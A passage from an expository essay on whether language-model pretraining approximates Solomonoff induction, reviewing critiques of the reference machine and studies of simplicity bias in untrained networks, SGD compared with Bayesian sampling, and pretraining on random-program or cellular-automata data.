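According to Zenil and colleagues, Wan and Mei have since revised their claim. In a later version, they describe the family's weight as a computable surrogate for the Solomonoff prior and explicitly assume that $M(x) \approx \overline{M}(x)$ for the text so far. The argument is now valid, but only because it assumes this approximation, which was the part that most needed proof.

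A weaker assumption would also be enough. The two sets of next-token probabilities agree whenever the ratio of $M$ to $\overline{M}$ is the same for every candidate token, even if $M$ is a trillion times larger. This weaker assumption also fails for the random-looking stream, because the ratio roughly doubles with each new bit.

On ordinary text, the conclusion may well be true because a universal inductor that has seen a lot of text and a low-loss model both match the same source. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't need the family of programs. The construction would tell us something new if it applied to sequences unlike the training text, but the assumption has the least support there.

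Zenil and colleagues also argue that the training objective cannot supply the missing step, because the cross-entropy loss contains no list of programs and no factor of $2^{-L}$. They allow that a network might still learn some bounded version of universal induction, but argue that a low loss doesn't imply that it has done so.

This is right about the loss, but Young and Witbrock's hypothesis also concerns the transformer and its optimizer, and a preference for short programs could come from those. Lucius's suggestion, that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights, doesn't involve the loss.

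Zenil and colleagues also tested whether better compression brings a predictor closer to the rule behind a sequence. They picked 48 rules for generating bits, gave several predictors the first 16 bits from each, and had them predict the next 64. Context-tree weighting, a classical compression method, had a far lower loss per bit than a small transformer trained on the same 16 bits (0.81 against 6.89), but both got only about 54% of the 64 bits right. Predictors that searched an explicit list of candidate rules did better, as expected, because the list contained the correct rule.

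More surprisingly, one of those predictors gave equal weight to every rule that fitted the 16 bits and got 75% right, while another weighted rules by program length, as the Solomonoff prior does, and got 65%. So the experiment supports the claim that compression alone is a poor test, but not the idea that prediction succeeds because of weighting by length. The transformer was also tiny, and Zenil and colleagues say it should not stand in for a large language model.

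Zenil and colleagues have an interest in this dispute, since they promote rival methods, which they present as a route towards Solomonoff-style induction. These include the Coding Theorem Method, which runs large numbers of small programs and counts how often each output appears, and the Block Decomposition Method, which extends those counts to larger objects by splitting them into pieces. Their objection to the lower bound is sound whether or not these methods work.

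### The model inside the reference machine

Wan and Mei's programs are short only because they leave out the model. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 128 billion bits. On an ordinary reference machine, every program in the family would have to include those bits, and the weight of about $2^{-3042}$ in the earlier example would fall to about $2^{-128{,}000{,}003{,}042}$. A program that simply lists the 1,000 tokens needs only about 17,000 bits, or 17 bits per token, assuming a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. On that machine, the model-based programs would therefore contribute almost nothing to $M(x)$.

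The comparison changes if $x$ is very long. Encoding each token in 3 bits instead of 17 saves 14 bits, which offsets the model's size after about 9 billion tokens. The argument could instead take a whole pretraining corpus of several trillion tokens as $x$, as in Young and Witbrock's comparison. The program could then include the model and still give a far better bound than listing the tokens, though this wouldn't show that the bound is close to $M$.

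Building the model into the machine also means that each training step changes the machine, and therefore the Solomonoff prior that $\overline{M}$ is supposed to approach. And it conceals where the model's knowledge comes from. On an ordinary machine, a universal inductor that has read only a twenty-word prompt has barely started to learn English. If the machine contains a trained language model, the inductor can predict English from the start, because the training text has in effect become part of its prior.

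Sterkenburg argues that this freedom to choose the machine makes the idea of approximation nearly empty. In practice, people approximate the Solomonoff prior by limiting how many programs they run and for how long. But for any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine on which that predictor is the only program within those limits, with the programs for everything else beyond them. The predictor then counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, whether it is a language model or a predictor that always expects a 1.

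The language model's lower loss on text does not show that it is the better approximation to Solomonoff induction, because that loss only measures how well the model matches the training distribution. A preference for simple hypotheses would not show this either. As Sterkenburg points out, every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length and favours whatever is short by that measure.

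The claim becomes informative if someone fixes the reference machine in advance and specifies how close the predictions have to be and on which sequences. Zenil and colleagues do something similar with a limited class of programs when they test existing language models. A proof that ever larger transformers trained on text approach a universal predictor in the limit would also make the claim informative, but neither Young and Witbrock nor Wan and Mei provide one.

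### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of reference machine, and nobody can compute it. Defenders of Solomonoff induction have standard answers to both problems. They say the choice of machine hardly matters in the long run, because the predictions of any two Solomonoff priors will almost certainly converge if the data come from a computable source. They also say that we can use computable approximations of the prior.

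Sterkenburg summarizes a 2023 argument by Neth that these answers conflict. The convergence result holds for the exact, uncomputable priors, but two computable approximations need not converge with each other, even on data from a computable source. Someone who relies on approximations therefore can't use the convergence result to dismiss the choice of machine as unimportant.

For example, Putnam's method of defeating a computable predictor builds, for any computable approximation $A$, a sequence on which $A$ never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Let $B$ be an even mixture of $A$ and the rule that generates this sequence. $B$ is also computable, and it has every hypothesis that $A$ has plus one more. On this sequence, $B$ soon predicts each bit with near certainty, so the two predictors' probabilities never converge, however much data they see.

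For language models, the dilemma matters mostly on inputs outside the training distribution's support, where two networks with low loss can still disagree. Calling both of them approximations of universal induction gives us no reason to expect them to agree there.

### A text-friendly machine or a universal prior that has read the text

One way to reconcile the two descriptions of pretraining is to assume a reference machine that favors text, which Wyeth found a stretch. Another is to condition the universal distribution on background information, and Wyeth expected in-context learning to resemble at least this second approach.

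It is easy enough to specify a text-friendly machine. Let $U$ be an ordinary universal machine, and let machine $V$ look at the first bit of its input. If the bit is 0, $V$ uses the remaining bits to sample text from a language model $P$. If it is 1, $V$ hands the remaining bits to $U$. On random input, each case occurs half the time, so

$$M_V(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}P(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}M_U(x)$$

$V$ is still universal, since it can run any program that $U$ can by adding one bit to the program. On ordinary text the first term dominates, so $V$'s predictions are nearly the same as the language model's.

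To condition on text instead, we keep machine $U$ and let the inductor read a corpus $D$ first. The probability of a continuation $y$ is then

$$M_U(y \mid D) = \frac{M_U(Dy)}{M_U(D)}$$

In a forum exchange about Wyeth's distinction, one participant asks how conditioning really differs from changing the machine, since a description of one machine can serve as background knowledge for another. The reply is that there are strong reasons to doubt that either operation can reproduce the other perfectly, and that replacing conditioning with a change of machine is probably known to be impossible. A possible reason raised in the exchange is that conditioning can rule programs out, while every universal machine can run all of them. The exchange doesn't settle whether knowledge of the internet would rule programs out in this way.

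That difference matters less than it seems for a finite corpus. Reading $D$ eliminates every program whose output does not begin with $D$. But for each eliminated program, there is another that prints $D$ and then prints whatever the eliminated one would have, so every computable continuation keeps a nonzero probability.

For any chosen universal machine, the total losses of the conditioned inductor and an inductor on that machine differ by at most a fixed number of bits on every continuation. The conditioned inductor's mixture includes programs that print $D$ and then behave like the chosen machine, so it can't do much worse than the other inductor. The chosen machine can also run $U$'s programs and discard the first part of their output, which limits how much better the conditioned inductor can do. This argument does not establish that the two losses match exactly.

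The fixed number can be about as large as the compressed length of the corpus, which may be trillions of bits for a pretraining corpus. Those bits contain everything the inductor learned from human text, so the two operations are equivalent only if we ignore what a human-data prior is meant to describe. A machine suited to text can make the number much smaller, but only because somebody has built the statistics of text into it.

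Conditioning seems the better description of pretraining, because it counts the corpus as data and leaves the learner's prior as it was.

However, neither operation turns the Solomonoff prior into the distribution of human text. If that distribution is computable, it can't be a Solomonoff prior on any machine, because those priors are never computable. The text distribution also lacks the second term in the formula for $M_V$. That term lets $V$ pick up a pattern such as alternating bits, as the universal inductor did earlier when its input switched from text to alternation. A pretrained network on its own provides only $P$. If it also picks up the alternation within a few dozen symbols, something in its weights must serve the same function as the second term, and none of these arguments shows that training on text puts it there.

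## Measurements of networks before training

If a pretrained network picks up a pattern such as alternating bits, some of that ability may come from the learner rather than the text. An untrained network has processed no text, so any preference in its output must come from its architecture and random initial weights. Researchers have measured these preferences directly, but their measurements leave out the optimizer, which is also part of the learner. The main dispute over the measurements is how much this omission matters.

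### Drawing weights at random

Researchers choose an architecture, draw all its weights at random, and record which function the resulting network computes. They repeat this many times with fresh weights. The share of draws that produce a function $f$ estimates its prior probability, $P(f)$, which they can compare with a measure of how complex $f$ is.

The smallest case is easy to calculate exactly. A single artificial neuron takes two bits, multiplies each by a weight, adds an offset, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions from two bits to one, so a draw with no preference would produce each of them 6.25% of the time. If the two weights and the offset are uniformly random between −1 and 1, the actual shares are very uneven:

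| Function | Output for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Share of random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 27.1% |
| Always 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 27.1% |
| Copy the first bit | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4.2% |
| 1 if either bit is 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4.2% |
| 1 if both bits are 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.1% |
| 1 if exactly one bit is 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0% |

Constant outputs are common because many combinations of weights produce them, not because anyone designed the neuron to favour them. The output is constant, for example, whenever the magnitude of the offset exceeds the combined magnitudes of the two weights. Lucius suggested the same effect for large networks. No single neuron can compute the last function in the table, but a network with one more layer can.

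### Functions of seven bits

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to functions that turn seven bits into one. Seven bits have 128 possible values, so each function can be written as a string of 128 outputs, and there are $2^{128}$ such functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The network had 10 layers of 40 neurons each, and the researchers sampled its weights 100 million times.

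As a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, they used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a method that reads a string from left to right and collects the patterns it has not met before. A repetitive string yields few new patterns and a random-looking one yields many. With $K(f)$ as this measure, the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

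The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the setup. The relation is only an upper limit, so complex functions must be rare, but a particular simple function can be rare too.

The formula resembles the Solomonoff prior's $2^{-L}$, and Sterkenburg lists this study among those that connect Solomonoff induction with deep learning. But Lempel–Ziv compression misses many patterns that a short program could produce, so a simplicity bias of this kind is not the same as the Solomonoff prior. Mingard and colleagues present the connection as something to explore.

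How steeply the probability falls turns out to matter a great deal, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as about $2^K$. If each of them has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, their combined probability is proportional to

$$2^{K} \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally probable. When $\alpha$ is 0.9, each simple function is still far more probable than each complex one, but the functions of complexity 120 are together 1,024 times as probable as those of complexity 20. A learner with this slightly weaker bias would mostly end up with complex functions.

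### Weakening the bias

Mingard and colleagues tested this by weakening the bias in an otherwise identical network. They used tanh as the activation function, the nonlinear step that a neuron applies to its weighted sum, and varied the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8. With tanh, drawing the weights from a wider distribution pushes the network into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The same change had almost no effect on networks with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

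At a standard deviation of 1, the combined probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, as if $\alpha$ were 1. At 8, complex functions had most of the probability. Some bias toward simple functions remained even then, since Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But that gives each of them a probability of only about 3 in $10^{14}$, too low to measure directly with 100 million draws, so the estimate presumably depends on extrapolation.

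They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test. When the target function was simple, the network with the weaker bias made significantly more errors. It usually learned a function more complex than the target, while the network with the stronger bias usually learned a simpler one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

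Larger initial weights weaken the prior, but they also change where training starts, and either could have caused the extra errors. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this by using the untrained networks to predict the outcome of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random training examples with probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$, so a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. They multiplied this likelihood by the prior over complexity and compared the result with the functions that training found. The prediction captured the main trends for both networks, so the measured priors explain much of the difference between them.

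The same pattern appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). A wider spread of initial weights and more layers led to more errors on new images. When Mingard and colleagues corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, the more strongly biased network lost some of its advantage. They could not calculate likelihoods for networks of this size, so here they argue from the resemblance to the seven-bit case.

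### Untrained and pretrained GPT-2

A language model's inductive bias can also be measured from the sequences it generates before training. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. They initialized the network at random, had it generate a sequence using only two distinct tokens, and repeated this with new random weights. This closely matches the coin-flip definition of $M(x)$, with random weights in place of a random program.

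In one experiment, researchers generated a million sequences of ten symbols and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has a complexity of 1 and 0101010101 has a complexity of 2. Simpler sequences were exponentially more common.

They then compared untrained networks with pretrained ones on sequences of 100 symbols, with 100,000 sequences from each source. The average complexities were as follows:

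| Source | Base | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 98.36 | 98.36 | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 98.00 | 97.99 | 98.00 |
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 60.81 | 48.41 | 46.34 |

The untrained networks differ from coin flips by about 0.36 and the pretrained ones by between 38 and 52, so about 99% of the difference appeared during training. Goldblum and colleagues emphasize that untrained networks also prefer simple sequences, and their statistical test confirms that this preference isn't due to chance. But the preference was very small on these longer sequences, and 100,000 samples are enough to detect an effect that small.

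The complexity measure probably understates the untrained networks' preference. Judging by the average for coin flips, it is again the length of the shortest repeating block, which counts only exact repetition. By that standard, 99 zeros followed by a 1 have a complexity of 100, because no shorter block reproduces the final 1.

Human text does not account for all of the other 99% either. It supplied the training signal, but it contains few long strings made up of two arbitrary tokens, so the averages for such strings also depend on the learner.

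A learner whose predictions are close to coin flips before it sees any data can still strongly prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. In the earlier three-rule example, suppose a learner gave the coin a starting weight of 0.99, rule A 0.009 and rule B 0.001. Before any data, its predictions would be close to coin flips. After 010101, it would still favour A over B by 9 to 1, and the two rules together would have about 39% of the weight. The averages for untrained GPT-2 measure the model's overall predictions, not its preferences among functions that fit the corpus equally well.

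### Where the bias comes from

Not all neural networks have the simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined random networks with two numerical inputs and one output, so each network's function can be displayed as a greyscale image. Simple functions look smooth and complex ones look like noise. They measured complexity by Lempel–Ziv compression, the average frequency of the waves that add up to the image, and the order of the polynomials needed to describe it. The three measures were closely correlated.

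Nearly every random ReLU network computed a simple function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, the functions became sharply more complex as depth or weight size increased. The number of neurons per layer had no effect on complexity.

Other components of modern networks also affected complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard range, made complexity almost independent of the size of the weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention layers in transformers do, raised complexity. Transformers combine all of these, and Teney and colleagues suggest that the effects partly offset each other.

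As a control, they built a network with no bias toward low or high frequencies. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it like any other network, but they found it practically useless because it had no bias toward any level of complexity.

They also generated 100-token sequences from untrained versions of GPT-2 and averaged the complexity of 1,000 sequences for each version. The standard network produced fairly simple sequences. Replacing its activation function with ReLU made them simpler still, while tanh and sine made them more complex, much as in the smaller networks. They always chose the most probable next token, which can turn a slight preference into constant repetition. This may be why the bias looks stronger here than in Goldblum and colleagues' averages.

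Teney and colleagues think that ReLU, residual connections and layer normalization probably became popular because researchers kept the architectures that worked well on real data. If so, the learner's prior isn't entirely independent of human data even before training, because people chose the transformer's design partly for how well earlier versions had learned from data such as text.

### Random sampling and gradient descent

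One could train a network by drawing random weights until a draw fit all the data. The functions found this way would follow the exact Bayesian posterior for the prior $P(f)$. This would take far too long for large networks, so people train them with gradient descent, which starts from one random setting of the weights and improves it in small steps.

Two participants in the discussion of Lucius's suggestion objected that gradient descent is a very different learner, because it tends to find a function only if a path of gradual improvements leads there from a typical starting point. A function can be simple, fit the data and take up a reasonable share of the possible weights without being reachable by such a path. Lucius agreed and called his account a simplified first approximation.

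The main example was parity. Suppose each input has 20 bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of ones appear in some hidden subset of those positions. The rule is short, since 20 bits specify the subset. It also takes few examples to identify. There are about a million possible subsets, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones that remain, so after 30 examples the chance that any wrong subset is left is less than 1 in 1,000. Ordinary linear algebra can then find the right one.

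Gradient descent has trouble with this problem because finding only part of the hidden subset doesn't lower the loss. If the subset has ten positions, a learner that has found nine still predicts no better than chance, because the tenth bit reverses the answer half the time. When the subset is large, the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct.

A random sampler wouldn't have this problem. If random weights compute the correct parity function with probability $2^{-1000}$, the dominance bound limits the sampler's total loss on the labels to 1,000 bits. The sampler would need a modest amount of data but roughly $2^{1000}$ draws of the weights. Gradient descent takes far less computation, but it doesn't guarantee such a bound on the loss.

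One of the participants added that a network might also learn parity by using concepts of language and logic it had already acquired from a richer task. What gradient descent can find therefore depends on what the network has already learned, and measurements of untrained networks don't capture this.

Networks can also fail on tasks like parity because of their architecture rather than because of gradient descent. Teney and colleagues trained networks to classify lists of whole numbers by the remainder when their sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. The label changes more often when the divisor is smaller, which makes the function more complex by their measures. ReLU networks could fit the training examples perfectly with divisors of 7 and 4, but they generalized to new lists only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers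 suitably scaled the inputs to those functions. Gradient descent could evidently find the rule in each case, so the ReLU networks failed because their architecture favors simpler functions.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) provides the most direct comparison of the two kinds of learning. They trained a network a million times, each time from new random weights, to distinguish odd from even handwritten digits. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped when the network classified all of them correctly. They then recorded the network's answers on 100 test images and treated each of the about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible sets of answers as a separate function.

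Drawing random weights until some fitted 10,000 images was not feasible, so the Bayesian side of the comparison relied on an approximation. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, the distribution of functions given by random weights approaches a Gaussian process, which can be conditioned on the training data and sampled. The comparison used a million of these samples.

Gradient descent and the Bayesian sampler mostly found the same functions. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method, and a function's two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the probability for gradient descent and 99.96% for the sampler. Average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the sampler.

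That last result also bears on another doubt from the discussion of Lucius's suggestion, where one participant saw no good evidence either way on whether Bayesian sampling of networks would generalize well. On this task, sampling with the Gaussian process did generalize well. But Mingard and colleagues also cite work by Wenzel and colleagues, who approximated the posterior of finite networks by a different method and found larger differences from ordinary training.

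The agreement also held, less precisely, for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere, and for several optimizers. It was weaker for a theoretical version of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. Functions that accounted for about a third of the probability under ordinary gradient descent never appeared under this version, although its error rate was similar. The details of training therefore have some effect on which functions a network learns, even when the test error hardly changes.

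Chiang and colleagues found that networks chosen without gradient descent, only because they fitted the training data, could generalize as well as networks trained with it. Teney and colleagues reproduced this with a different loss function, but not with their network that had no preference between frequencies. They also took an architecture biased towards simplicity and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function. Training still didn't lead to complex solutions, so much of the bias seems to come from the architecture and not only from the starting function.

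These results are compatible with the parity example because a network can get better at recognizing digits gradually, whereas partial progress on parity doesn't lower the loss. Predicting text seems closer to recognizing digits, since learning which words are common lowers the loss before a network has learned any grammar. But predicting some text, such as the middle digits of a long product, requires exact calculation, and there a simple rule might be much harder for gradient descent to find than we would expect from its length.

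These experiments also differ greatly from pretraining. Mingard and colleagues' 2020 networks were fully connected, convolutional or LSTM models that answered yes-or-no questions, and they usually stopped training once they had fitted every example. A language model predicts a distribution over many thousands of tokens, and it normally finishes training without fitting its whole corpus. In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues say that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the initial preference for simplicity. If they are right, studying random weights can explain why networks generalize at all, but much of what distinguishes a language model's learner from other learners will appear only during training.

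## Experiments that keep the learner and change the data

Besides sampling random weights, researchers can tell the two priors apart by training a standard architecture with a standard optimizer on synthetic data. If two copies of the same learner, trained on different data, make different predictions, the difference comes from the data. Some researchers have even used an approximation of the Solomonoff prior as the training distribution.

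### Training on the outputs of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated each training sequence by running a random program and recording its output. The programs are in a minimal language with seven instructions, which move a pointer left or right along a tape of memory cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, open or close a loop, and print the number. They picked the instructions at random, so a particular program of $L$ instructions has a probability of about $7^{-L}$. This is the Solomonoff prior's $2^{-L}$ with seven symbols instead of two. To keep the computation finite, they ran each program for at most 1,000 steps and let it print at most 256 symbols.

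The training distribution is therefore a resource-limited Solomonoff prior, and an ideal model of it would predict each sequence by Bayesian updating over programs. As the limits on time and length rise, the ideal model approaches the Solomonoff prior, rescaled so that next-symbol probabilities sum to 1. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that this follows "tautologically" if the network can represent the distribution and training finds it, and they call these assumptions unrealistic.

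Zenil and colleagues objected that the cross-entropy loss contains no factor of $2^{-L}$. In this experiment the factor comes from the data, so the loss doesn't need to include it. After training, the base model's prior is approximately the universal prior, whatever the learner's prior was.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also prove that the generator can favour some programs over others without losing universality. The main condition is that every program keeps some positive probability. The resulting prior equals an ordinary Solomonoff prior on a different universal machine, so adjusting the generator amounts to choosing the reference machine. This is useful in practice because most random programs print something trivial. Only about 0.02% of uniformly sampled programs gave output that the researchers considered interesting, and a generator fitted to those programs raised the share to 2.5%. The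 networks in their experiments, however, were trained on data from the uniform generator.

The networks were transformers, LSTMs and three other recurrent designs, each in three sizes. The largest transformer had only six layers. Each network trained on 64 million sequences.

In one test, they trained the same kinds of network on binary sequences in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. Context-tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian predictions for this source, and the largest transformers and LSTMs matched it. An ordinary network can therefore learn to predict like a particular Bayesian mixture from samples alone.

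Nobody can compute the universal predictor's loss on the program outputs, so the researchers used an upper bound on it. For a sequence printed by a ten-instruction program, the bound is about 28 bits, or 2.8 bits per instruction. On average, every network's loss was below the bound, and larger networks generally did better. But the bound counts only one program per sequence, so we can't tell from this how close the networks came to universal induction.

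The networks also transferred some of what they had learned. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested them on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. They describe the transfer as remarkable, but in the caption to the results they report only "a small increase in accuracy" for the transformers. They point out that text has an advantage over program outputs as training data, because people wrote it and it suits the tasks people care about. A universal machine may give those tasks little probability.

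### Random computation and real text

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tested whether training of this kind helps with real text and code. The training sequences come from random networks instead of random programs. The generator feeds noise to an LSTM with random weights and stores the output. New random LSTMs then take stored outputs as input, so some sequences have passed through many networks.

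These random LSTMs are untrained networks like those researchers sample to measure a learner's prior. Bloem trains a transformer on their output, so the LSTMs' inductive bias shapes the transformer's training distribution.

Bloem proves that, under certain conditions, the distribution after each pass dominates the one before it, and that after enough passes, it dominates anything a universal machine can print in a fixed number of steps. But the guarantee weakens exponentially with each pass, so it does not extend to the full Solomonoff prior.

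The transformer then had to predict characters from Wikipedia, a German book and JavaScript code, without training on any of them. Pure guessing would give a loss of 8 bits per character. A stronger baseline was a Markov model, which predicts each character from up to five preceding ones, using counts from the same 512-character context the transformer received. The transformer did substantially better than the Markov model, and larger transformers did better still.

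It did not beat the Markov model on most of the artificial data. In one of the tasks it failed to solve, each group of six random bits is followed by the same six in reverse, so half of the sequence is perfectly predictable. Bloem concedes that calling the current method "universal" is a slight overstatement.

A transformer that has never processed English can still learn from a 512-character English prompt that some letters are common and that strings such as "the" recur. Most of the benefit presumably came from this ability to look for patterns within a sequence, which it learned from training on random computation.

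Bloem then trained one of these models on Wikipedia and on Linux source code. It learned faster than the same architecture starting from random weights, by about a million training sequences, though both reached a similar loss in the end. This comparison doesn't count the roughly 20 million artificial sequences the first model had already processed. Bloem justifies leaving them out by arguing that one pretrained model can serve many later tasks.

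Bloem also tried the random programs of Grau-Moya and colleagues as a source, with larger limits on memory, length and time, but they worked less well than random LSTMs. One possible reason is that LSTMs run efficiently on graphics processors and so do more computation in the same time. Another is that the functions random LSTMs favour suit natural language better. If so, the choice between two sources that both aim at universality matters a lot in practice, even though in theory they differ only by constants.

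*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) likewise remarks that "not all universal priors are equally efficient". A transformer with 59.5 million parameters was trained on step-by-step records of random programs running. It then reproduced the execution of unseen programs written by people with no wrong tokens, even when the records were up to 60 times longer than those in training. A scaffold helped the network by managing its context. The task was also easier than induction, because the network was given the program to run and didn't have to infer it from its output.

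### Choosing which programs to learn from

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, measured how much the choice of programs matters. They start with two randomly initialized transformers, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs, a universal machine runs them, and the learner trains to predict the output. The generator gets a reward when training on the output would move the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving, which suggests that the output extends something the learner is already picking up. The researchers had first considered rewarding outputs that were hard to predict, but a program can easily produce those by printing random bytes, which contain nothing to learn.

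For comparison, they trained learners on programs from a fixed prior that favours short ones, much as Grau-Moya and colleagues had done. Both methods could draw on the same set of programs. With the fixed prior, the loss on text, images, speech and music fell much more slowly as computing power increased. The learners from self-play could also reverse strings and add numbers when given some examples in the prompt, while those trained on the fixed prior showed little sign of such abilities.

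The fixed prior does badly because useful programs are rare under it. A sample of 164 million programs contained arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The self-play generator had produced all of these by its 512th round of training. The dominance bound applies to the exact universal prior, but a network that learns this prior from samples can hardly learn to recognize a pattern that never appears in its training data.

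Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on sequences from random grammars, which have nested phrases somewhat like those of human language. These learners did better than the self-play learners on text and code but worse on images, music and speech. A designer who knows the target is language can therefore get a better prior for it than self-play gives, though a worse one for other kinds of data.

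To interpret their results, Cowsik and colleagues split what a model learns from natural data into contingent information and universal predictive structure. The name of a country's capital is contingent, and no amount of computation can derive it. The tendency of sequences to repeat themselves or to nest one pattern inside another is universal, in their sense, because many different processes produce it. They describe the loss on each kind of natural data by a curve

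$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the computing power spent on self-play and $E$ is a floor that the loss approaches. The exponent $b$, which measures how quickly the loss approaches the floor, was 0.123 for text. Published values for models trained on text itself range from 0.048 to 0.099. The researchers cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data.

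The exponents are weak evidence for this suggestion. They describe how fast the loss falls, not how low it gets, and a model that has never had access to contingent information approaches a higher minimum loss. The models also had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used text and DNA to select training settings such as the learning rate, although no model trained on either.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of up to 3 billion parameters on artificial data before training them on text. The data come from a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A small random network repeatedly updates every cell based on its neighbours, and each training sequence uses a new network. To predict a sequence, the transformer has to infer that network's update rule from the earlier grids.

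The models trained on 164 million tokens of automata data before training on ordinary text. The 3-billion-parameter model ended with a perplexity about 6% lower than a model that started from random weights. (Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, so this is a reduction in loss of about 0.09 bits per token.) It reached the other model's final loss with about 1.6 times fewer tokens. In a separate comparison, training first on automata data helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of text.

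The best automata depended on what came next. Web text benefited most from those whose output was hard to compress, and code from those of intermediate complexity, which roughly matches how compressible web text and code are themselves. Data with no words in it can thus be more or less suitable for text. (Seen from the later training on text, the automata only change the initial weights, so this is also an experiment on the learner.)

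### Choosing a prior by choosing the tasks

Statisticians can use the same technique with much narrower priors. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller et al., 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks. The designer writes a program that draws a random hypothesis and then a small dataset that fits it, and a transformer trains on millions of these datasets to predict missing values. Its loss is lowest when it gives the exact Bayesian prediction for the designer's prior. Suppose each dataset is a series of flips of one coin. If the designer draws the coin's bias uniformly from 0 to 1, the best prediction after three heads is a 0.8 probability of a fourth. If the designer draws only biases between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability is about 0.52. Bloem points out that such a prior is usually easy to sample from even when Bayesian inference with it is hard, and the network learns to do the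 inference.

This works if the network reaches the lowest possible loss. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies a case in which the network doesn't. Each task is a list $w$ of eight numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A training sequence contains examples of one task, each pairing an input $x$ of eight random numbers with the output $w \cdot x$ plus noise. The transformer predicts each output from the examples before it. The researchers kept the network and its training the same and varied $M$, the number of different tasks in the training data.

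They compared the transformer with two Bayesian predictors. One has a prior that consists of exactly the $M$ training tasks, all with equal weight. Its estimate of the current task is an average of the training tasks,

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $S_i$ is the sum of the squared errors that task $i$ makes on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The other predictor is ridge regression, whose prior is the Gaussian distribution from which the tasks came:

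$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Here $X$ and $y$ hold the inputs and outputs of the examples, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This predictor gives some weight to every possible task, including those that never occurred in training.

The two predictors differ most on a new task. Suppose each task is a single slope, the noise variance is 0.25, and the training tasks have slopes of 1 and 2. The prompt then contains four examples in which an input of 1 gives an output of −1. Ridge regression estimates a slope of about −0.94. The predictor with the two-task prior favors a slope of 1 over a slope of 2 by odds of about $e^{40}$ to 1, because its prior allows only those two slopes and 1 is closer to the data. More examples like these would increase the odds further.

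Raventós and colleagues found that the transformer behaved like the first predictor and could not solve new tasks when it was trained on few tasks, but behaved like ridge regression and solved new tasks almost as well as possible when it was trained on many. The change occurred between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ training tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000, though this threshold is specific to their setup.

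For any finite $M$, the predictor whose prior contains only the training tasks has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. A transformer that behaves like ridge regression departs from this optimum, which raises its training loss but lets it solve new tasks. The training distribution alone would favour the optimal predictor, though only slightly when $M$ is large, so something in the learner must favour ridge regression by enough to outweigh that difference.

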